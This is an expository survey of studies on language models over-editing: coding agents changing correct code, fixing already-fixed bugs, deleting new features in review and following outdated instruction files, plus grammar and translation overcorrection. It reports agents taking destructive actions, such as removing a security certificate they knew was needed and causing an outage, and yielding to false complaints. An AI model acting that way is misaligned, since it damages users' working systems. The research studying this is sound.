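GPT-5.5 devised the types and assigned the labels, although it had also written many of the repairs. The two most common types were the same when Zhu and colleagues excluded GPT-5.5's repairs. Five models that independently labeled a sample agreed well on every type except contract drift, where agreement was moderate. Contract drift is probably the most dangerous type, because other code may depend on the old output. For example, a program that reads the log line by line would stop working after the change in the table, even if the repaired function passed all its tests.

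The mix of causes looks different on larger tasks. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two language models to judge why some successful patches were longer than the human fix. The models attributed the extra length to verbose code in about 60% of cases, to work outside the task's scope in 50–65%, and to overly defensive code in only 20–30%.

### Is the extra code good engineering?

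Many programmers would defend some of these additions. Careful engineers validate inputs and handle missing values, and five tests can't show that a check is useless. If the extra code prevents a later failure, a measure that penalizes it favors the worse repair.

Zhu and colleagues tested part of this objection with a blinded audit of 100 passing repairs that had a high excess. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 (82.3% of the cases with a clear verdict), judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide on 4. In those 17 cases, a high excess meant only that the model had found a different good repair. Only one person did the audit, and another developer might have judged fewer edits unnecessary.

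Chai and colleagues inspected patches that fixed every known bug but still lost precision. In 66.8% of them, the model had changed correct code. In 9.8%, it had added a redundant check, which they considered harmless and often reasonable. In only 1.9%, it had fixed a bug in the reference solution that nobody had noticed.

Repairs that change more than the bug requires can also break things. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a request to add one option to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A model working alone wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In a second setup, other AI agents reviewed the plan, and one of them brought up the case of a user calling a certain function separately. The main agent wrote code for that case and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found a similar mistake in EDIT-Bench, where 5 of 12 top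 models deleted a method for printing a table when the user had asked for a new method to save one.

An input check is good engineering if bad inputs can reach the function, and the programmer usually knows better than the assistant whether they can. The check also changes behavior, since the function may now reject an odd value it used to accept. When the request is to fix a bug, it is better to fix it and mention the missing check, much as Anthropic wants Claude to point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. A request to make the function robust would justify adding the check.

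### Newer models and larger programs

Developers have since replaced the leading models in both benchmarks. Chai and colleagues tested some later models on a harder set with multi-line bugs, drawn partly from real software projects. On that set, GPT-5.5 reached 60.9% precision, compared with 37.1% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8%. These models are no longer current either. OpenAI now has the GPT-6 series, and Anthropic has Claude Opus 5.5.

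Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models worked as agents in GitHub's Copilot tool on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python issues, and on DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages. Goel and colleagues took 7,660 successful patches, undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests. If the tests still passed without a block, they counted it as unneeded. They graded the human developers' patches the same way.

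On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. Outside test files, the models changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a model's patch were unneeded, a slightly smaller share than in the developers' patches. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more.

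The comparison with developers depends on the tests and tasks used. When Goel and colleagues also checked how the code behaved on further inputs, the models went from 2.3 points ahead of developers to 4.5 points behind. This check probably favors the developers because it uses their patches as the reference, but the original tests miss some code that a project needs. Models may also have seen SWE-bench Verified tasks in training. On DeepSWE, models and developers were about level, but 58% of the models' extra edits were code, and the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

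These results show that patch size alone can greatly exaggerate over-editing. They don't show that newer models have stopped over-editing small functions, because Goel and colleagues used different tasks and a different measure. The unneeded code that remains takes effort to review, since 89% of the blocks that Goel and colleagues checked changed how the program behaves. The amount also varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task.

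Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix itself, and little of it was left over from debugging. Removing it afterward was hard. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every change in their patches and drop the rest, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code and broke 1.8% of the patches. An automatic method that deleted any block the available tests passed without removed 67.3%, but more than half of the code it deleted was needed, and about one patch in nine stopped working.

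## Coding agents that edit code which needs no change

Bug reports often stay open after the bug is fixed, because the programmer didn't close the report or because two users reported the same bug. An agent that receives a stale report should check the code, find that it works and leave it alone, but many agents edit it anyway. Researchers have found this action bias, the tendency to make a change when none is needed, in coding agents that handle bug reports, review code and maintain documentation.

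### Bugs that someone has already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark built from 200 random tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real Python issues that Goel and colleagues also used. These tasks normally give an agent a bug report and the unrepaired code. FixedBench gives the agent the same report, but the code already contains the human developers' repair. The agent may add tests, comments or documentation, but any edit to executable code counts as a failure.

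The main setting made the repair easy to discover. The agent could read the project's version history, where the latest entry was the repair, and could run the tests without installing anything. The five models tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B) made needless edits in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

Most of these edits did not touch the reported bug. In the runs where Sonnet 4.6 changed the code, 87.1% included a fix for a similar problem that the bug report did not mention, and 47.1% included an edit that did not change the program's behavior. A few of the fixes for similar problems may have been useful, but FixedBench counts all of them as failures.

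Agents given better evidence that a bug was already fixed were somewhat more likely to leave the code unchanged. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the version history and left the agent to install the software itself, the rate of correct abstention fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. When they instead added a correct test for the repaired bug, the rate rose to 72.7% and 70.0%. Even with a passing test for the reported issue, the agents changed the code in more than a quarter of runs.

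### Four ways to ask

Gloaguen and colleagues also varied the request. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | What the agent reads | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | "Please edit the codebase to address the following task", then the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | The report, then instructions to reproduce the issue, fix it and check the result | 65.5% | 47.5% |
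| Abstain or Fix | The same steps, but with no changes if the issue is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Reproducing a bug means running the code to trigger the reported failure. The failure doesn't appear in repaired code, so an agent that tries to reproduce it should find nothing to fix. But the instruction to reproduce the bug made no real difference for Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini did 13 points worse with it than with the bug report alone.

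The last prompt differs from the third mainly by one line: "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes." Compared with the bare report, correct abstention with this prompt was 15.5 points higher for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 points higher for GPT-5.4 mini. For GPT-5.3 Codex, running in a different coding tool, correct abstention rose from 57.6% to 83.5%. The line worked almost as well when the agents had no version history and no working installation. More reasoning had no significant effect.

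The line did not stop agents from repairing real bugs that nobody had tried to fix. On the ordinary versions of the tasks, Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.0% with the bare report and 72.5% with the longer prompt. GPT-5.4 mini solved 60.8% and 65.5%, respectively, a difference within the margin of error.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents hold back when the prompt presents making no changes as a successful outcome. But the agents may simply have followed instructions more closely than their users would want, since the Reproduce prompt tells them to fix the issue whether or not there is one, and the last prompt forbids changes if the issue is gone. Either way, a user who sends only a bug report can't rely on the agent to consider doing nothing. Some agents, including Sonnet 4.6 in 19.5% of runs, edited the code even with the last prompt.

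### Repairs that only look finished

An agent that has learned to leave repaired code alone may also leave broken code alone. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, try to fix the original bugs and kept 150 of its failed patches. They applied each one to the code and gave the agent the bug report. The bug was still there, so this time the agent needed to make a change.

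With the bare report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The Abstain or Fix prompt raised these over-abstention rates to 81.3% and 93.6%. The agents repaired very few of the bugs with either prompt. The repair rate fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini, but both drops are within the margin of error.

GPT-5 nano had failed on all of these bugs, so they were already hard. But without the failed patches, Sonnet 4.6 repaired 27.3% of the same bugs and GPT-5.4 mini repaired 24.4%, so the patches greatly lowered the repair rates. One possible reason is that agents test only the example in the bug report, which an incomplete patch may already handle.

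Under both prompts, Sonnet 4.6 left broken code alone at least as often as it left correct code alone. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the extra line made agents more willing to stop without making them better at judging whether a repair was complete. Adding the line would probably help a team with many stale reports, but it could do more harm than good for a team whose earlier agents left half-finished patches.

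### Reviews of correct pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, submitted for review. For *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) wrote 30 pull requests for well-known open-source projects, planting faults in 25 and leaving five correct. Three Claude models each reviewed every pull request five times. Their instructions were to compare the change with the project's conventions and structure, fix any problems it introduced and keep the edits minimal. The table gives the results for the five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model.

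| Model | Left alone | Edited code | Deleted the new feature | Mean lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 (64%) | 0 | 7.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 (100%) | 0 | 8.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 (80%) | 5 (20%) | 21.6 |

Fable 5.1, the largest and most expensive of the three, changed the most. In a fifth of its runs, it removed the feature that the pull request was meant to add. It did the same in 44 of 125 runs on the pull requests with planted faults, where it could quickly remove a fault by deleting the new file that contained it.

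In a second setup, an external checker called CodeAssure compared each pull request with the project's rules and gave its findings to the agent. CodeAssure reported nothing to fix on the five correct pull requests, and the agents made no changes to the code in any of the 75 runs.

This evidence comes from only five pull requests, and repeated runs on the same ones add less information than new ones would. The agents also had no build tools, so they couldn't compile the code or run tests. As Wynter points out, asking the agents to fix any problems also suggests that problems exist. Wynter recorded whether the agents changed correct code, but not whether each edit made it worse. Some edits may have been harmless or even slight improvements, though deleting a correct feature is much harder to defend.

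The comparison with the checker is weaker still, because the two groups of agents had different instructions. One group had to review the change broadly, while the other had to fix the checker's findings and so had nothing to do when there were none. Wynter did not test whether an empty list of findings would restrain an agent that had also been told to review the change broadly. Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, although the outcomes of all the runs are public.

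External feedback doesn't always prevent needless edits. When Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 received GitHub Copilot's review comments on the same correct pull requests, each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. The agents that used the checker stopped because it found no problems, but a reviewer that comments on every change never gives an agent that reason to stop.

An agent can also rely too much on a checker. One faulty pull request broke four calls to the same function, but the checker, CodeAssure, reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call. Without the checker, it had fixed all four calls in every run.

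### Two further tests of abstention

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran a smaller version of the FixedBench experiment with four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick), ten tasks and five runs per task. Each model submitted a patch for an already repaired bug in 60 to 90% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 did best, leaving the patch empty in 40% of runs. On real bugs it submitted a patch every time but solved only 44%, so a high rate of submitted patches is weak evidence of whether an agent is right to act.

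Mehta's rates are not directly comparable with those from FixedBench because Mehta counted any non-empty patch as a false action, while Gloaguen and colleagues allowed new tests and documentation. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69.2% of the runs where it correctly left the program alone, and those runs would be failures under Mehta's rule. Mehta's ten tasks are also too few for precise estimates. Still, the result shows action bias in models from several companies, with a different and very simple agent tool.

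Documentation agents face the same decision when a program changes and its user guide may need an update. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) contains 292 cases from open-source projects, 205 that needed an update and 87 that did not. Each agent saw either a code change or a reported gap in the documentation, and had to write a patch or abstain. The table gives the results for the 117 cases that Liu and colleagues kept private for the main comparison.

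| Model | Wrote a patch when one was needed | Abstained when none was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.3% | 85.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 80.5% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.3% | 28.6% |

The models that missed the fewest needed updates generally made the most needless ones. But these agents did to some extent distinguish cases that needed an update from cases that didn't, whereas the agents facing failed patches in FixedBench hardly distinguished them. GLM 5.2 made the right decision more than 80% of the time in both kinds of case.

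Needless edits would matter more in everyday use than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues estimate that for every routine pull request that needs a documentation change, about six do not. If the rates in the table held for that mix, about 82% of GPT-5.5's patches would be needless, and even for Claude Opus 4.8 the share would be about half.

Agents often wrote needless documentation because of a misleading cue, such as an internal name that sounded like something users would see. When they missed a needed update, it was often because theySearched the guide for the feature, found nothing and decided that the project had left it out on purpose, although they were supposed to add the missing text.

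Some of the labels in DOGBENCH are uncertain. Some cases are labeled "no update needed" only because nobody made a related documentation change within 90 days, and somebody may have forgotten to make one. Liu and colleagues ran each agent once per case. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents.

### Mistaken complaints about correct work

Besides reporting bugs that no longer exist, users may complain about work that was correct all along. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested Gemini models with simulated users who objected to working code without naming a failing case. The agents made unnecessary edits after 56 to 80% of these complaints, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

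Bui then had the agents keep a private checklist. Before reading the user's reply, each agent wrote down its main claims about the work, how it had checked each one and how confident it was. If the user's complaint was vague, the agent was instructed to keep work it was confident in and ask which case had failed. It was to investigate if the complaint was specific. Unnecessary edits fell to between 23% and 50%.

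The checklist worked much better when it was written before the complaint. In a separate test on finished reports and calculations, agents spoiled 54.7% of the correct ones after a mistaken complaint. The figure was 12.0% with a checklist written before the complaint and 45.3% with the same checklist written afterward. When simply told to stand firm, one model left the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports it received partway through a coding task. With the checklist, it attempted a fix for all of them, though there were only 11.

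*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which someone falsely blames correct work for a later problem. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent found that there was no replacement and recognized that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but it removed the certificate anyway and caused an outage. Across all the tasks, the worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was correct.

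Mao and colleagues designed these tasks so that the agent could not settle the dispute with the information it had. The right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. The rates they report therefore don't apply to ordinary bug reports, which an agent can often check by running a test.

### Failing to notice, or feeling obliged to act

An agent may make these needless edits because it doesn't recognize that the code is correct, or it may recognize this and still treat the request as an order to change something. The first problem calls for better evidence and judgment, while permission to leave the code alone might be enough to fix the second.

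Models often misjudge correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python functions with descriptions of what each function should do, and asked whether each function met its description. The models could not run tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest of the five, wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct functions in one collection and 58.5% in another. Together, the five models attributed nearly half of their wrong rejections to a supposed logic error. In another 14%, the model had added a requirement that was not in the description.

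Something similar happens in real projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) describes a review agent that warned about a possible input problem. The developer replied that the code four lines above handled it.

Most of these functions are far smaller than a real project, and an agent that can run tests has better evidence, so the records of what agents did in FixedBench are more informative. Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 of Sonnet 4.6's runs, defined ten kinds of behavior, and had GPT-5.4 look for them in the other runs. About 80% of GPT-5.4's labels were right, and it missed a quarter of the behaviors that human readers found, so the figures are approximate.

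With the bare bug report, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 70 of 200 runs. It had acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in about 18 of those runs, and the rest contained no clear sign that it had noticed. In the runs where it edited, it was less likely to have tried to reproduce the bug first, and it checked the version history 31.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% in the runs where it left the code alone. So with this prompt, most needless edits fit the first explanation.

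With the Reproduce prompt, the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was gone rose from 68.0% to 79.5%, but correct abstention rose only from 65.0% to 65.5%. Sonnet 4.6 must therefore have recognized that the bug was gone in at least 28 of the 69 runs in which it made needless edits. With the Abstain or Fix prompt, which allowed the agent to leave the code unchanged, recognition was almost the same at 81.0%, but correct abstention rose to 80.5%.

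Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what the agent believes it has to do to succeed. They suspect that this belief comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change. Their figures support the conclusion for agents that have checked the code, but less well for agents given only the bare report, which is probably closer to what agents usually receive. The failed patches are a further reason for caution, because an agent that assumes a bug is gone whenever it sees a recent attempt to fix it would seem perceptive when the code was already repaired, but would also leave broken code alone.

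Instruction files tell an agent how to work on a project, and outdated ones provide the clearest cases of agents noticing that an instruction conflicts with the code and following it anyway. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. In those runs, 86.2% of its choices in new code still followed the outdated file.

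OpenAI's Codex tool, running GPT-6 Sol, went further and rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, so it is unclear whether it had detected it. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, saying that existing code takes precedence when it disagrees with the documentation. After that, neither agent rewrote any existing code.

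Xu and Wu attribute the behavior to training that teaches models to give instructions more weight than text they retrieve with tools. This training helps protect models from malicious commands hidden in files or web pages. A bug report reaches the agent as part of an instruction, while the evidence that the bug is gone comes from tools, so the same training might explain some of the needless edits in FixedBench. Xu and Wu did not test bug reports, however.

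The two explanations also overlap, because a request for a fix can change whether a model judges the code to be correct. When Jin and Chen asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected version, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 73.2% of the correct functions in one collection, up from 26.2% when they asked only for a verdict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. The models had to give their verdict before writing any fix, so the request for one seems to have been enough to make them more likely to find fault. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports the same bias and proposes that the model list what the code must do, then check each item.

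The order of the agent's work may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that once a documentation agent expected to make an edit, it tended to look for somewhere to put the text. It did not reconsider whether the guide needed an edit, even when it later found evidence that none was needed. Bui's checklists also worked far better when the agent wrote them before reading the complaint. Developers could therefore have an agent judge the existing work before it sees a request to change it. This is difficult with a bug report, because the agent needs the report to know what to check, but it could at least test the reported behavior and record the result before it has permission to edit.

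## What language models change when they edit prose

A coding agent can often run a program to find out whether it works, but there is no equivalent test for prose. Two good editors may correct the same paragraph differently, and both versions may be fine. A text also has its author's voice. In the Millbrook notice, changing "drowsy" to "sleepy" does little harm, but after fifty similar changes the notice might no longer sound like the school wrote it.

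Researchers usually compare a model's edits with what a person did to the same text. The person may be a student revising an essay, an annotator correcting a learner's grammar or a linguist correcting a machine translation. A large and consistent difference from the human version needs explaining, though a difference alone doesn't prove that an edit was wrong.

### Eighty-six student essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and comments to three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They tested each model with five separate instructions: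 a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar edit, completion of an essay from its first paragraph, and expansion.

To measure changes in meaning, researchers turned each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays farther and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human-written essay.

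The models also replaced many more words than the students did. On a measure of vocabulary difference, where zero means none, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With the general instruction, Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. The models' general revisions had 57 to 90% more adjectives and 40 to 60% fewer pronouns than the first drafts, making them more formal and less personal. They also had 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative words. The students typically changed these features by less than 5%.

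One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The sentence was already grammatical, but Claude Haiku, given the grammar instruction, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, though this no longer follows, and dropped "perhaps". It also added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

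The results for "minimal" edits need more caution. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this instruction as asking only for necessary corrections, but the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model that followed this prompt would write a new version of similar length. Claude Haiku replaced more vocabulary with it than with the general prompt (0.57 compared with 0.48).

The grammar prompt is a better test of restraint, and without the expert's comments it produced much smaller shifts in meaning. On one set of embeddings, the average shift was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" prompt. On a second set, adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the shift for both models. The comments also dealt with claims and evidence, so they conflicted with the instruction to revise for grammar. These models seem able to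 keep mostly to grammar when the request is clear. But changing a few words can reverse a claim without moving the embedding very far, so a small average shift doesn't rule out reversed claims.

These figures measure how much the essays changed, not whether they improved. The students' revisions are also an imperfect standard, because a student in a hurry may have changed less than the comments called for. Each model revised each draft only once, but people often ask for several rounds of revision, as researchers have done with scientific abstracts.

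### A hundred people writing about money

In a separate study, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write a new essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 of them to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of the people with access, 28 had the model generate little or none of their text, and 27 relied on it heavily.

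Compared with people who wrote alone, the heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Their essays were also 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question, as classified by GPT-4o. The light users rated their essays much as people who wrote alone did, and their essays covered a similar range of content.

The random assignment determined who had access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with weak opinions about money may have relied on it most, which could explain some of the neutral essays. The study of student essays avoids this problem because the models and the students revised the same drafts. But those students never saw the models' versions, so only the randomized study shows how people felt about text that a model had helped to write.

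### Grammar correction and the F0.5 score

Researchers in grammatical error correction distinguish two kinds of editing. Minimal-edit correction fixes only errors, while fluency correction also rewords a text to sound like a native speaker's. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, note that minimal edits are essential in teaching, where learners need to find and revise their own errors without losing what they meant to say.

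The usual score for minimal-edit correction compares a model's edits with those of human annotators. Here precision (*P*) is the share of the model's edits that match the annotators' corrections, and recall (*R*) is the share of those corrections that the model made. F0.5 combines them:

F0.5 = 1.25·*P*·*R* / (0.25·*P* + *R*).

Standard tests of grammatical error correction give precision more weight than recall. A model with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.67, but one with those figures swapped scores 0.44. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) explains that these tests use texts by learners of English, and that the field considers a wrong suggestion worse than a missed error. A learner may not recognize a wrong suggestion and may remember it as a rule. Recall still counts, so a model can't get a high score by making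 only one safe edit.

Karpo and Chernodub tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their plain prompt asked for a corrected sentence, or a copy of the original if it had no errors. All seven found many of the errors but overcorrected, changing a lot of text that the annotators had left alone. Precision was often below 45%.

A second prompt told the models to make minimal, precise edits and not to paraphrase. It raised the F0.5 scores of six models by 1.1 to 10.9 points and barely changed the score of Claude Opus 4.6. But recall fell by 6 to 22 points, meaning the models missed more real grammar errors. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 45.3% to 56.4% while recall fell from 46.9% to 27.6%. By contrast, the similar preservation instruction in the experiments on small Python functions reduced needless edits without lowering the pass rate.

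Adding eight examples of good corrections restored some of the lost recall for most models. Karpo and Chernodub also put several sentences into each request to save time and money, and found that this made models edit less. They suspect that a longer text spreads the model's attention more thinly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.32 on a standard test when given an improved prompt and several sentences per request. The best single model trained specifically for minimal edits, by Staruch and colleagues, scored 78.70. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously scored 64.91 on the same test with a simpler instruction to edit minimally. The improved prompt lists what to correct and what to leave alone, and one of its five examples is a sentence that needs no edit. A general-purpose model can therefore come close to a specialized one, but only after considerable work on the prompt, which few people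 who type "fix my grammar" will have done.

Staruch and colleagues trained Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to correct grammar, using data with different shares of correct sentences. When every training sentence contained an error, the model's precision was 60.7% and its recall 58.8%. With about a third of the sentences already correct, precision rose to 69.0% and recall fell slightly to 57.1%. With about 60% correct, precision was 71.4% and recall 53.4%. Developers of earlier grammar correctors often removed correct sentences from the training data because those systems missed too many errors. Large language models instead make too many changes, so examples of text that needs no change are more useful to them.

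### Edits to text that is already correct

Everyday writing usually contains fewer errors than learners' essays. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, tested three small open models on both kinds of text. The table shows what share of each model's edits matched the annotators' corrections.

| Model | Learners' essays | Mostly clean web text |
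|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.8% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 19.8% |

On the web text, 64% to 80% of the models' edits matched none of the annotators' corrections. Part of the drop in precision is expected, as with the documentation agents, because clean text contains fewer real errors to find. Precision is the share of edits that match a correction, so these figures do not show what proportion of error-free sentences the models changed. Larger models may do better.

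Some of the unmatched edits were probably right. Staruch and colleagues discovered this by accident when they used a larger Llama model to clean up the spacing in the annotators' corrected sentences. In one set, the model also changed the wording of 6.5% of the sentences. A manual check found that about four fifths of those changes were necessary, so at least 5% of the corrected sentences in that set still contained errors. These missed errors make models appear to over-edit somewhat more than they do, but are far too rare to explain precision of 20 to 36%.

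Goto and colleagues reduced overcorrection without training by having a model correct each sentence eight times and keeping only the edits that appeared in enough of the versions. A missing article has few possible corrections, so the same one tends to recur, while rewording for style varies between attempts. On the web text, the best rule was to keep an edit only if all eight versions contained it. This rule raised Llama's precision from 19.8% to 37.9% but lowered its recall from 61.5% to 33.1%. Its F0.5 score rose by 14 points, though that gain depends on how heavily the score favors precision.

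*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes the reverse approach, which provokes overcorrection to catch more errors and then removes the excess. The first step raised recall for missing, wrong and unnecessary words. But when GPT-4o mini and two older models were prompted to do the second step, they did not balance missed errors against unnecessary corrections as well as the researchers had expected.

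The format of the answer can also make it easier for a model to leave text alone. Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Reducing Sequence Length by Predicting Edit Spans with Large Language Models*, trained models to output only a list of edits and their positions, or "None" if the text needed no change. A model using this format can't alter a sentence without listing the alteration. Kaneko and Okazaki also describe the opposite fault, over-abstention, in models trained to write out the whole corrected text. Most of the words in their training examples stay the same, so these models tend to copy the input and leave errors in it.

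### Machine translation and the do-nothing baseline

Automatic post-editing systems correct translations from another system. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began running a yearly competition for them in 2015. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) explains that the official baseline is a "do-nothing" system that leaves every translation unmodified. To beat it, a post-editing system has to do more good than harm over the whole test set.

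This was possible while the translations came from older, statistical systems. *Log-linear Combinations of Monolingual and Bilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2016) reports that post-editing reduced the number of edits needed to match a human-corrected version from about 25 per 100 words to 21. By 2018, the best gains on statistical translations were nearly 10 points on BLEU, which scores overlap with a human version out of 100.

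Neural translation systems made far fewer errors, and automatic post-editors had much more trouble improving their output. *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018) calls its results on neural translations weak overall and suggests that this "might constitute the end" of neural post-editing for strong neural systems. *UdS Submission for the WMT 19 Automatic Post-Editing Task* (2019) reported an insignificant gain of 0.46 BLEU points over making no changes. One suggested reason is that the training data contained few real corrections by human post-editors. *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?* (2020) showed that a post-editor could still notably improve neural translations, but only after training on many more human corrections than statistical translations had required.

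Large language models have since gone through a similar cycle. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models improved neural translations in 2024, even in less widely used languages. In 2025, most of the translations came from language models, and post-editors struggled again. Three teams submitted six systems, which received 6,000 translations with information about their quality. The table shows the average change in COMET, an automatic score trained on human ratings. Leaving every translation unchanged would score zero.

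| What the system did | Average change in COMET |
|---|---|
| Translated the source again with one of six language models | +0.020 |
| Improved fluency, reasoning through the corrections | +0.003 |
| Corrected errors with the help of written explanations | −0.006 |
| Corrected errors only | −0.006 |
| Improved fluency | −0.010 |
| Replaced only the words marked as wrong | −0.011 |

Four of the six systems did worse than leaving the translations alone. Padmanabhan (2025) describes the winning system in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?*. It wrote a new translation instead of editing the existing one, which seems to count against restraint. Padmanabhan also notes that post-editors are known to overcorrect. But small edits are not necessarily safe either, since Padmanabhan also entered the system that replaced only the marked words, and it came last.

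Replacing a machine translation is also less of a loss than replacing someone's essay, because no author chose its wording and the source text still shows what it should mean. The gain was small, and it depends on an automatic score. Lavie and colleagues found that the new translations were no closer in wording to professional human ones. The improvement was largest for translations into Icelandic, which fits a pattern from earlier years in which weaker translations left more room for useful corrections. The competing systems used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are no longer current.

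*LangMark* (2025) is a collection of about 207,000 marketing translations from English into seven languages, each corrected by a professional linguist. The researchers gave language models 20 similar examples for each translation and told them the translation might not need any changes. GPT-4o improved on the unedited translations in six of the seven languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made them worse in all seven, often by changing sentences that the linguists had left alone. Models that edited fewer sentences, but chose them more accurately, generally scored best.

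But all the models, even those that often changed good sentences, made fewer edits than the linguists. Many of the faults were hard to find without knowing the context. In one case, the German translation of "pitch" used the word for tar instead of the word for a sales presentation. The models were both making needless changes and missing necessary ones, which a general instruction to edit less would not fix. The scoring may also favor cautious models too much, because a model that finds a real fault but words the correction differently from the linguist can lose points.

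*Confident but Wrong* (2026) describes two small models that edited translations from English into Sinhala, a language with relatively little training data. One left the translation unchanged 48.0% of the time, and the other 71.5%. The first edited more often but succeeded less often, in 2.5% of cases compared with 4.0%. Most of its extra edits concerned fluency, especially punctuation.

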